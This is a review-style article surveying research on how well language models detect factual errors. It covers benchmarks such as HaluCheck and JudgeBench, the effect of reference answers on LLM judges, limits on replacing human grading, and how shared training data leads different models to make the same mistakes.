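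The type of fact mattered as well. GPT-3.5 caught more than 80% of the errors about geography and companies but less than 40% of those about people and entertainment. Training-data coverage could explain this difference, but so could the number of plausible answers, since a country has few neighbours and a person could have had many occupations.

A subject's popularity had a mixed effect in a study of single claims. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) compared 18 ways of detecting false claims without search. A method based on the probability of the claim's wording did better on popular subjects and failed on the rarest. But asking the model for a verdict in words outperformed other methods by the most on rare subjects. Llama 3.1 8B had written these claims itself, so its guesses about obscure subjects may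 have been easier to recognise as doubtful.

### Knowledge or general ability

For the Chinese half of HaluCheck, Qiu and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the 14 models' own writing. They had the models describe subjects from Chinese Wikipedia, split each description into individual claims, and calculated the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. This share correlated with the models' scores for locating the planted errors at 0.83, or at 0.74 using ranks alone. They suggest that models use the same memory of facts for both tasks.

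With only fourteen models, a standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.83 is wide, running from about 0.54 to 0.95. Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the models as independent when they come from only six families. Accuracy in writing is also an imperfect measure of knowledge, since a model can raise it by leaving out claims it is unsure of.

The larger worry is that models also differ in general ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro is probably better than Llama 3.1 8B at following instructions, comparing details and quoting the right words, as well as at recalling facts. Many unmeasured differences like these would produce the same correlation even if knowing more facts didn't help models catch errors.

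A strong link between answering questions and catching errors does not require stored facts, as evidence from mathematics shows. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and then judge one another's solutions. Models that solved more problems were also better judges, both in mathematics and on college-level knowledge questions. Obscure facts play little part in the mathematics problems, so general ability must explain most of the link there, and it could also explain most of the link for knowledge questions.

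The link also weakened on knowledge questions that most models got wrong, where stronger models were hardly better judges than weak ones. A judge's success depended, too, on which model had made the errors. In mathematics, Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3 32B, whose mistakes were more consistent and so looked more convincing.

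HaluCheck includes a rough control for general ability. In a separate part of the test, models look for errors in records of AI agents' work, such as a tool result that the agent misread, which takes careful reading but little knowledge of the world. If general ability alone explained how well models find factual errors, the models that do well at that should also do well here. The correlation between the English location score and accuracy on these records, calculated from the published results for the 14 models, is only about 0.45. This is only weak evidence that knowledge plays a separate role, because 13 of the 14 models scored between 66% and 72% on the agent records, which leaves little variation to explain.

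In some pairs of models, the one that knows more is no better at locating errors. On SimpleQA in English, *KoSimpleQA* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B answered 12.9% of the questions correctly and Qwen3 32B 5.7%, even though Llama declined to answer 65% of them and Qwen only 2%. On HaluCheck's English passages, the slightly newer Llama 3.3 70B had a location score of 25% and Qwen3 32B had 27%. Llama's extra knowledge seems to have helped only with corrections. Llama corrected 40% of the errors it located, compared with 33% for Qwen.

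In *ClaimCheck* (2025), without evidence, GPT-4o judged 53.2% of a set of real-world claims correctly and Qwen3 4B, a far smaller model, judged 52.0% correctly. Stored facts may be of little use to either model here, because real-world claims often concern recent or disputed events.

### Answering a question and judging the answers

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) compared how well models answer questions with how well they judge answers to the same questions in *JudgeBench*. They collected several answers to each question from GPT-4o and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. This gave them 350 pairs of answers in the same style, each with one right answer and one wrong answer. A judge sees each pair twice, with the order reversed, and must pick the right answer consistently.

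The table compares four models on the 154 knowledge questions and the 42 coding problems.

| Model | Knowledge: answering | Knowledge: judging | Coding: answering | Coding: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61% | 62% | 88% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 51% | 74% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48% | 56% | 67% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33% | 49% | 64% | 26% |

On knowledge questions, the models that answered best and worst were also the best and worst judges. Tan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are highly correlated. Four models are too few to establish this, and with 154 questions, the 5-point gap between GPT-4o and Llama as judges could be due to chance.

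The judging scores are also surprisingly low. A judge that guessed afresh each time would pick the right answer in both orders only 25% of the time, not the 50% that Tan and colleagues treat as the level of guessing. A model that always judged correctly when it could answer the question, and guessed afresh otherwise, would score 71% with Claude's knowledge and 62% with GPT-4o's. Both models scored about 10 points lower than this. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) likewise found that models correctly graded only 80 to 90% of answers to questions they had solved themselves.

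Solving problems and finding errors in someone else's answers are evidently different skills. In coding, all four models solved more problems than they judged correctly, and Gemini scored 38 points higher at solving than at judging.

Extra reasoning helped judges much more with reasoning problems than with knowledge questions. When Tan and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o3-mini from low to high, its judging score rose from 69% to 90% on reasoning problems but only from 63% to 68% on knowledge questions. Its mathematics score also rose by only 4 points, but it started at 84%. The difference between reasoning problems and knowledge questions would be expected if a checker can work out the answer to a problem but has to have learned a fact.

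### The gap between English and Chinese

Comparing the same models across languages partly controls for general ability, because each model serves as its own baseline. In HaluCheck's location scores, Qwen3 235B leads Llama 3.3 70B by 3 points in English and by 19 in Chinese. In detection accuracy, Llama leads by 2 points in English and Qwen leads by 4 in Chinese. An advantage due to general ability or size should appear in both languages.

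All eight models from Chinese developers except Qwen3 8B had higher location scores in Chinese than in English, and all six from American developers except GPT-5 Mini did better in English. Chinese developers presumably train on more Chinese text, which would cover more facts about Chinese subjects. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) found a similar pattern in recall, with models ranking differently on Chinese and English questions.

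This HaluCheck result suggests an effect of training-data coverage more strongly than the others do, but several other causes could contribute. Llama may read Chinese less well, and so miss errors even about facts it has stored. Its post-training may have included less practice in Chinese. The researchers collected the Chinese and English passages separately, so the two tests also differ in subject matter and perhaps in difficulty.

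Some of the shift also comes from how often the models answered "uncertain". Qwen3 235B gave that answer on 27% of the English passages and 16% of the Chinese ones. A model that answers "uncertain" quotes no errors, so this lowered its English location score more than its Chinese one. Llama's rate also fell, from 16% in English to 10% in Chinese. Refusals have an even larger effect in other tests. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that small models asked for a verdict in words refused or gave similar non-answers to as many as 58% of non-English claims.

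A Qwen model also assigned the location scores, and another model from the same developer helped plant the errors. When GLM-4.7 graded the answers instead, the models' location scores correlated at 0.99 with the originals, so the choice of grader probably matters little.

Giving the checker the relevant text might show whether it misses errors because it lacks the facts or because it reads poorly. If it still misses them, poor reading is the more likely cause. *AfrIFact* (2026) tried this in African languages, where mid-sized open models performed close to chance, and providing evidence made only a small or inconsistent difference. The paper interprets this as models relying on stored knowledge and making little use of the evidence, but weak command of the languages would have the same effect. Chinese is far better represented in training text than these languages, so the result may not carry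 over to Llama and Qwen in Chinese.

### Reasoning, search and training on errors

Qiu and colleagues tested three ways to improve checking, mostly on Qwen3 models. With reasoning turned on, the models were better at detecting, locating and correcting errors in real passages. In one example, a passage attributed the webOS operating system to Samsung televisions, and the model caught the mistake by recalling in its reasoning that LG uses webOS and Samsung uses Tizen. Here reasoning helped the model retrieve a stored fact. Reasoning also complicates the comparison between model families, because the closed models reasoned at a medium setting before giving a verdict, while the Llama models have no reasoning mode.

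Web search generally helped more than reasoning did. The weaker models gained most, as one would expect if they lacked more of the facts. But even with search they could still trail the best models working without it, so they must also have been worse at using what they found. Vazhentsev and colleagues saw the same pattern with three small models from different families. Search raised the models' average AUROC from 0.69–0.75 to 0.77–0.78 and nearly eliminated the differences between them, which suggests that missing knowledge caused much of the original gap. GPT-4.1 without search still scored higher, at 0.84.

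A fine-tuning result is the hardest to explain by training-data coverage. Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and 14B on 5,000 examples, half of them with planted errors. The models got better at detecting, locating and correcting errors, even though the training and test passages shared no facts. They must have learned something other than the answers, and the researchers think they learned what planted errors look like.

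The English passages offer weak evidence for this. Qwen3 8B's base model had a perplexity of 12.1 on the altered passages and 11.1 on the originals, where higher perplexity means the text was harder to predict. The difference might reflect stored facts, but it might also come from unnatural wording that any careful reader could notice without knowing the facts.

On tests from other sources, the fine-tuned models did better on Chinese text but worse on English text. Training on one kind of planted error can therefore raise a model's HaluCheck score without making it better at checking facts. Two model families with equal knowledge could score differently if one was trained on more examples of that kind of error in post-training.

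### Passages about things that do not exist

HaluCheck also contains 500 encyclopedia-style passages in each language about invented subjects, such as the Kingdom of Virell and its Order of Selvath. No training text covers them, so a checker has to detect that the name is unfamiliar and determine what that implies.

The published score is the share of passages that a model flags as false, with half a point for "uncertain". On this measure, the weaker models seem to win. Qwen3 8B scored 96% in English and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 53%. Separating the two kinds of answer gives a different picture. (The figures for passages flagged and accepted are calculated from the published scores.)

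| Model, English passages | Flagged as false | "Uncertain" | Accepted as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 92% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 93% | 7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41% | 58% | 1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 95% | 2% | 3% |

Hardly any model accepted the invented passages. The scores differ because some models judge a passage false when they don't recognize a name in it, while others only express doubt. Doubt is the better response, since models also fail to recognize many real people and places. The test has no true passages about equally unfamiliar subjects, so it cannot measure how often models like Qwen3 8B would reject true passages of that kind.

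The models differed more in Chinese, where Llama 3.3 70B accepted 22% of the invented passages and Qwen3 235B accepted 4%. Neither model had facts about these subjects, so training-data coverage of the subjects cannot explain the gap. Llama may be less able to judge which Chinese names and institutions should be familiar, which would also make it worse at checking real Chinese passages.

### Errors that people make

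Most of these tests use errors that models wrote. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) instead starts from 234 corrections published by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Some involve kinds of mistakes that rarely appear in collections of model errors, such as confusing gallons with barrels, leaving out a factor of ten thousand, or typing a manager's surname with a wrong character that sounds the same.

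The researchers imitated these mistakes by replacing words and numbers in other Nikkei articles, and asked models to mark the wrong words. GPT-5.4 found 39% of them, and 79% of the words it marked were actual errors, which gives an F1 score of 52%. Two models with about 8 billion parameters had F1 scores of 11% and 15%. Fine-tuning on similar errors raised their scores to 36% and 31%.

The researchers sorted the errors by what a reader would need to notice them, and most required knowledge of the world. GPT-5.4 and the better fine-tuned model both did much worse on these errors than on ones that contradicted the rest of the article. Among the errors that required knowledge, both models did relatively well on wrong units and misplaced digits. If an article gave the record for the heaviest person as 635 grams instead of 635 kilograms, a reader could tell it was wrong without knowing the record.

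GPT-5.4's score fell to 17% on 147 of Nikkei's real mistakes. Iwamoto and colleagues attribute the drop to the need for background knowledge that the articles don't state, and to errors more complicated than simple word swaps. Training-data coverage may also contribute. Few texts besides the article are likely to mention that a company's capital was 35 million yen and not 30 million, or how a particular manager writes his name. If a model's training text includes the uncorrected article, the model may have learned the mistake as a fact.

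## Experiments that give the checker the correct answer

If a checker misses errors only because it lacks the facts, its mistakes should disappear when it is given the correct answer. HaluCheck's web searches tested this only partially, because the checker still had to find the answer among the results rather than receiving it directly.

### Finance questions with and without a reference

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, ran the test on 1,200 responses from six models, which each answered the same 200 questions. Financial professionals wrote 160 of the questions and their reference answers, spending about an hour on each pair. The other 40 were mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older chatbot test. Three people marked each response as correct, incorrect or not sure, and the researchers dropped the 14% of responses without a clear majority.

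Five of the models then acted as judges. In single grading, a judge decided whether one response was correct. In pairwise grading, it chose between a correct response and an incorrect one, and saw each pair in both orders. The judges had also answered the questions, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong.

They measured agreement with the human graders by Cohen's kappa:

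κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If 80% of responses are correct, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 80% of the time, but its κ is 0. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that most developers validate their judges with *p*ₒ alone, which systematically overstates how well judges distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones.

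When GPT-4o graded single answers without a reference, its κ was 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.21 on those it had answered incorrectly. With human-written references, κ rose to 0.59 and 0.67 respectively, so GPT-4o no longer graded worse on the questions it had got wrong.

Part of the original deficit may be a statistical artefact. Questions that GPT-4o gets wrong are probably hard for other models too, so few responses to them are correct, and κ tends to fall when one verdict is rare. A judge with a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% has a κ of 0.60 if half the responses are correct, but only 0.35 if a tenth are. The rise from 0.21 to 0.67 doesn't have this problem, because both values are for the same responses.

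Pairwise grading avoids the artefact altogether, because every pair contains one correct and one incorrect response. In each cell of the table, the first figure is κ on questions the judge had answered correctly, and the second is κ on questions it had got wrong. (These are the 2025 figures. A 2026 revision of the paper changes some of them slightly.)

| Judge | No reference | Judge's own answer | Human-written answer |
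|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 / 0.28 | 0.78 / 0.14 | 0.86 / 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 / 0.27 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.91 / 0.80 |
| Phi 4 | 0.60 / 0.22 | 0.83 / 0.13 | 0.83 / 0.65 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.34 / 0.10 | 0.45 / 0.08 | 0.65 / 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.12 / 0.16 | 0.45 / 0.09 | 0.53 / 0.52 |

When given a reference answer, GPT-4o and Llama went from agreeing with people little better than chance to agreeing strongly on the questions they had got wrong. For the three best judges, a human-written reference also closed about half or more of the gap in agreement between questions they had got right and questions they had got wrong. Across all the questions, the small Qwen model with references (0.56) agreed with people more than GPT-4o did without them (0.47).

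The two weakest judges, Yi and Qwen, fit the explanation less well. References raised Yi's κ by 0.31 on both kinds of question, so its gap stayed the same, and Qwen had no gap to close. Even GPT-4o improved from 0.51 to 0.86 on questions it could answer itself. Judges evidently make many mistakes on questions they can answer, and a reference helps with those too, perhaps because the judge no longer has to work out the correct answer while assessing another one.

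### Why the checker's own answer does not help

When a judge had answered a question correctly, its own answer was a good reference, and Phi 4's was as good as a human's. On questions they had answered incorrectly, all five judges agreed with people less when they used their own answers than when they had no reference, although the difference for each judge was within the margin of error.

Using a judge's own answer as the reference gives the judge no new information. If that answer is wrong, a correct response looks wrong because it conflicts with the reference, while a response with the same mistake looks right. Without a reference, the judge might have found the correct response convincing, particularly if it has hidden knowledge of the answer.

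A model can write the reference as long as it is correct. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, κ was 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, which people had verified, but this difference was not statistically significant. κ fell to 0.21 when the researchers deliberately falsified the references, compared with 0.46 when they gave no reference. Incorrect references are a practical risk because developers often let a model write them. GPT-4 wrote the references for the 40 MT-Bench questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of those references were wrong or inconsistent.

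### Missing answers and missing facts

A judge can know all the relevant facts and still not have the answer. Two finance questions, for example, concern IFRS 16, an accounting standard for leases. The first is about how the standard treats short or low-value leases, which is mostly a matter of recall. The second is about how a two-year lease of telephones, with payments of $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000, affects the accounts for 2023. The expert spreads the $21,000 evenly over two years, takes nine months' worth ($7,875) and subtracts the $3,000 already paid, which leaves $4,875 to record as an accrued expense.

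A judge might not know the rule, or might know it and still make a mistake in the arithmetic. The reference would help in either case because it includes the full working. The rest of the test also mixes questions of knowledge and calculation. The sample questions in the *No Free Labels* collection on Hugging Face, which contains the released data, range from the difference between two types of pension plan to the loan-to-value ratio of a set of securities. The agreement figures combine both types of question, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from supplying facts.

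In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested a judge on questions with a single right answer. Its balanced accuracy was 65% with neither a source nor a reference answer, 85% with the source text, and 92% with the reference answer. Most of the judge's shortfall therefore came from not having the information.

They also gave relevant text to two models that were answering questions instead of checking answers. Llama 3.1 8B answered 32% correctly without the text and 93% with all of the text, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 45% to 95%. The gap between the two models shrank from 13 points to 2, as expected if they differed mainly in the facts they had learned, although scores this close to 100% leave little room for a gap.

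Another of their results comes from a collection of claims paired with documents. The best judge without the documents had a balanced accuracy of 59%, and the worst judge with them had 78%, even though the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 or more. This gap is weaker evidence about stored knowledge than it seems, because a claim in this collection counts as correct only if its document supports it, and a judge can't learn from pretraining what an unseen document contains.

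### Generosity without a reference

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, first tested what judge models knew about a task, then varied whether the prompt included a reference answer and where it appeared. In experiments covering three languages, the judges gave too much credit to wrong answers when they had no reference. Adding one reversed as many as 85% of their verdicts in some settings, though the usual effect may be much smaller. A comparison with human grades for a subset of the answers showed that these changes were generally improvements.

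Lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain why the judge accepts wrong answers, since Qwen3 8B rejected most of HaluCheck's invented subjects. A high threshold for flagging errors would explain it, and a reference answer might lower that threshold simply by prompting the judge to look for a mismatch.

As a control, Krumdick and colleagues gave judges the reference answer to an unrelated question, which provided something to compare but no useful information. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, κ was 0.50 with the unrelated reference and 0.46 with no reference. This small difference suggests that a reference helps because of its content.

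### When the reference contradicts what the checker believes

A reference answer can help only if the judge follows it. *Judging Against the Reference* tested whether judges do so by replacing correct reference answers with false ones, using up to 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. Random swaps used another answer of the same type from the dataset, for example changing the name of Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. In plausible swaps, GPT-5 supplied a more believable alternative, such as one goalkeeper in place of another.

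The 13 judges had to grade answers against the reference they were given. If the reference was "Bing Russell", a judge was supposed to accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan". The table shows how often five of the judges graded correctly after random swaps on NQ-Open.

| Judge | True reference, true answer | True reference, false answer | False reference, same false answer | False reference, true answer |
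|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 98.5% | 26.8% | 91.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.4% | 95.7% | 54.3% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.9% | 98.1% | 50.6% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.4% | 98.1% | 98.2% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5 | 99.7% | 97.1% | 98.7% | 92.6% |

With true references, all five graded almost perfectly. With false ones, GPT-4o rejected nearly three-quarters of the answers that matched the reference.

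Stored knowledge seems to make judges resist the reference. The researchers read GPT-4o's reasoning in 50 cases where thinking step by step had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the reasoning relied on the model's own knowledge over the reference. Judges also resisted false references more when the substituted person was famous. A model has stored information that contradicts a reference naming Elizabeth II as a goalkeeper, but it may have none about an obscure person. Resistance was also stronger for facts that never change than for fast-changing ones, which a model is less likely to have stored reliably.

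In all these cases, the judge that overruled the reference was factually correct. For fact-checking, it matters more whether a judge with a false belief accepts a true reference. Another of the paper's tests comes close to this, using questions where the judge's own answer differed from the true reference and comparing grading against each of the two. Accuracy was nearly the same, so the judges followed the true reference about as well as they followed their own answer. However, some of the judges' answers barely conflicted with the reference. For example, GPT-4o had answered "secularism" where the reference was "separationism".

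The paper's results for newer models suggest that the failure is not a fundamental limitation of LLM judges, although the paper calls it one. GPT-5's accuracy fell by no more than 2.8 points in any of the eight combinations of dataset and swap type. On NQ-Open, random swaps lowered Qwen3 30B's accuracy by 29 points but lowered its reasoning version's by only 7. Some larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family.

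Changing the prompt only partly helped GPT-4o. Telling it to rely solely on the reference cut its loss on NQ-Open from 37 points to 23. Asking it to reason step by step reduced its losses from plausible swaps but increased its loss from random swaps on science questions from 49 points to 66. Reasoning gives a judge more opportunity to detect that a reference is false, and the models trained to reason may be better at following the reference anyway, as the task requires.

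### The errors that remain

Even when the reference is true and the judge follows it, the judge has to decide whether an answer means the same thing, which can be hard if the reference is incomplete. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, found that judging a set of 624 answers by reference lists led to 66 wrongful rejections and 5 wrongful acceptances. Most of the wrongful rejections came from gaps in the lists. Adding a reference can therefore make an overly generous judge too strict.

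Giving the judge more facts reduces this strictness. Feng and colleagues built a grader that accepts any answer matching a list of reference answers and otherwise consults a note based on Wikipedia passages. On new test answers, it withheld an average of 8% of the credit that correct answers deserved, while a correct-or-incorrect judge that saw only the list withheld 20%. But it also gave wrong answers an average of 7% of full credit, compared with 3% from the other judge.

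References help least when a question has many acceptable answers. Kumar and colleagues found that giving a judge the original article made its criticism of news summaries more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. The judge presumably treated differences between two good summaries as errors. Dates and names rarely cause this problem, so references are more useful for checking isolated facts than long texts.

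Some judges also misread what they are supposed to grade. *Judging the Judges* (2024) gave judges the reference answers and asked them to grade deliberately wrong responses, including irrelevant words such as "Yes" and "Sure". Llama 2 70B accepted many of them. One suggested explanation is that it was grading the reference by mistake. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment without references, unrelated answers were the easiest to catch, so a reference may sometimes introduce errors that a closed-book checker would not make.

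Krumdick and colleagues found that judges wrongly accepted their own responses more often than those of other models, whichever kind of reference they had, though human-written references narrowed the difference.

### How many human labels a checker can save

Verified references require human work, so researchers would like to have people grade a few answers and a judge grade the rest. Suppose people grade 200 of a model's answers, and a judge grades the same 200 and 10,000 others. The judge accepts 80% of the 10,000. On the shared 200, the judge accepts 76% and people accept 70%, so the judge's acceptance rate is about 6 points too high. Subtracting 6 points from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 74% for the model's accuracy.

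This method, called prediction-powered inference, removes the judge's average bias, but the small human sample still limits how precise the estimate can be. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved how much the judge can contribute. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the human grades become worth at most

1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

times their number, where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. They then proved that *ρ*² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the graded model is right. The factor is then at most 2, so the judge can save no more than half of the human grades.

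The condition is less demanding than it sounds. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer also agrees with people 90% of the time. A more discerning judge with the same agreement makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. At best, it catches all 100 wrong answers but also rejects 100 right ones. Then *ρ*² is 0.44, and 100 human grades are as informative as 180 would be without the judge. If it instead misses 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones, *ρ*² is 0.20, and 100 grades are as informative as about 125.

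On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the factor stayed below 2 except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the probability that the judge gave each answer, instead of a simple verdict, raised the factor, but not above 2 when the graded model was at least as good as the judge.

Without the correction, a judge can reverse the ranking of models by accuracy. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right on every question the judge gets right and on some others. The judge marks those other right answers as wrong, so the most accurate model gets the lowest score.

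Dorner and colleagues point out that the limit may not apply when judging is much easier than answering. Checking a birthday is easier than recalling one, but a checker may still save only a modest amount of human grading. Suppose a model gives the right date for 70% of people, and a checker has learned the right date for 70% and guesses about the rest. If the checker's gaps are independent of the model's errors, its verdicts are right 85% of the time, but by the formula above they multiply the value of the human grades by only 1.8. If the checker's gaps are the same people the model gets wrong, the factor drops to 1.7. If the checker has also learned the same false dates as the model, it accepts every answer and saves no human work.

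## When the checker and the answerer make the same mistakes

Two checkers can know the same number of facts and still differ greatly in how many of a model's errors they catch, because to catch an error a checker needs the particular fact that the model got wrong. In the birthday example above, the model was right about 70% of people, and each checker knew 70% of the dates. With 1,000 people, the model makes 300 errors. The independent checker's gaps are unrelated to those errors. The same-gaps checker lacks exactly the 300 dates that the model got wrong, and the same-errors checker has learned the model's false dates for those people. The independent and same-gaps checkers guess when they lack a date.

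All three would score about 85% on a test with equal numbers of true dates and random false ones, as the formula (1 + *k*)/2 predicts, but they perform very differently on the model's own answers.

| | Independent | Same gaps | Same errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 85% (255 of 300) | 50% (150 of 300) | 0% |
| Right answers rejected | 105 of 700 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers accepted | 640 | 850 | 1,000 |
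| Share of accepted answers that are right | 93% | 82% | 70% |

A checker that knew only the 300 dates the model got wrong, and accepted everything else, would catch every error without a false alarm. A checker can therefore be useful even if it knows less than the model. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) estimated how much a second model's answers could help detect Llama 3 70B's errors, and found a possible gain on TriviaQA even when the second model was weaker.

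### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Stanford's HELM, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

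Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different developers, by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. On Hugging Face, a shared base architecture added another 8 points. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often. By the published coefficients, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on wrong answers more often than two average models do, by about 14 points on HELM and 5 on Hugging Face.

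These rates measure shared false beliefs only indirectly. Test writers design wrong options to be plausible, so models trained on quite different text might still pick the same ones. Some official answers are probably also wrong, and two models that both pick the true answer to such a question would be counted as sharing an error. This would affect accurate models most, because they make few other errors. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to correct than others.

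In one study, a model's answers served as the answer key for grading other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grading model, especially those from the same developer, because errors they shared with it were marked correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models.

### Why judges favour similar models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure the similarity of two models with a score called CAPA. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, with chance agreement defined as the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. The full version uses the probability each model gives to each option. In a simpler version that uses only the chosen answers, two models that are each right on 60% of four-option questions would agree by chance on 0.6 × 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.4)/3, or 41%.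 If they agree on 65%, their CAPA score is 0.40.

In one study, nine language models graded 39 models' free-text answers to hard questions without seeing reference answers. Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%). Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the graded model's accuracy.

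Goel and colleagues compare this to recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves, but overlapping knowledge alone would produce the same pattern. In the birthday example, the same-gaps checker accepts 850 answers and the independent checker accepts 640, though neither prefers a familiar style. Part of that difference arises because the same-gaps checker rejects fewer right answers, so a high score from a similar judge doesn't measure how many errors the judge missed.

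Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when they came from different developers. Harder questions explained little of this trend. They measured similarity with multiple-choice questions, and they say they have not established what effects it has.

### Shared gaps in factual knowledge

Leaderboard questions mix facts with reasoning. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested facts alone in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*. They asked five open models from four families about 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in both Arabic and English. They sampled eight answers to each question and classed a fact as unknown if fewer than a quarter of the valid answers were correct. Between 67 and 93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and language.

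In the paper, for pairs of models from different families, 75 to 91% of the facts unknown to at least one model were unknown to both. The same measure for known facts was only 16 to 61%. Much of this difference arises because the models knew few of the facts. If two unrelated models each lacked a random 80% of the facts, the overlap would be 67% for unknown facts and 11% for known ones. Both measured overlaps were larger than chance would produce, 1.1 to 1.6 times as large for unknown facts and 5 to 12 times as large for known ones.

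The study also found that 76 to 99% of the facts that one model did not know were unknown to a model from another family. This matters for checking because the second model had even weak knowledge of only 1 to 24% of the facts the first one lacked. It might still recognise a few more true answers than it could recall, but the study did not test this.

Aijaz and colleagues argue that a shared gap in coverage would produce this overlap, but note that they observed the models' behaviour, not their training text. Since developers of open models routinely train on Wikipedia, that text probably stated many of these facts, but too rarely for the models to learn them.

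Models can complement each other more when a question has several correct answers. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tested such questions, Kimi K3 gave every verified answer for 52% of them. Choosing the best response to each question from 32 model configurations raised this to 81%, although a real user would not know which response was best. No configuration gave every verified answer to the other 206 questions. Such failures were more common when an answer was less widely reported.

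Shared ignorance matters for checking if it leads two models to accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement. Its rate is

*FA* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts and *ρ* is the correlation between those errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims independently, both accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%.

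Davidson and colleagues measured false agreement between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 on three kinds of facts that differ in how much people write about them. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures, assuming for the correlation that the two models erred equally often.

| Statements about | Both accepted a false statement | Expected by chance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
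| S&P 500 closing prices | 3.0% | 0.9% | 0.24 |
| NBA scores | 17.2% | 7.5% | 0.48 |
| Lottery numbers | 40.2% | 29.1% | 0.45 |

The two models' errors were less correlated for share prices than for games and lottery draws, which are less widely reported. A general tendency to say "yes" would raise the rate of false agreement but not the correlation. Gaps in training-data coverage could explain the correlation. Both models did worse on older events, so they were probably guessing about the same games and lottery draws.

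### What causes shared errors

The most obvious cause of shared errors is overlapping web text in the models' training data. Kandpal and colleagues found that the frequency ranking of facts is nearly the same across independently assembled English corpora. Two models trained on overlapping text can miss the same fact or learn the same falsehood, though models can also share errors for other reasons.

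| Cause | What the two models share | Does coverage explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Both corpora omit a fact or state it too rarely | Ignorance of the fact | Yes |
| Both corpora repeat a false statement | A particular wrong answer | Yes, if coverage includes the falsehoods a corpus states |
| One model trained on the other's output | Some of its right and wrong answers | Partly |
| Similar guessing habits | A particular guess when neither knows | No |

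Two models may both be wrong because neither learned a fact, but that doesn't explain why they give the same wrong answer. If neither has any information about a birthday and each picks a date at random, they will almost never pick the same one. Models that often agree on wrong answers must also have learned the same falsehoods or share a way of guessing.

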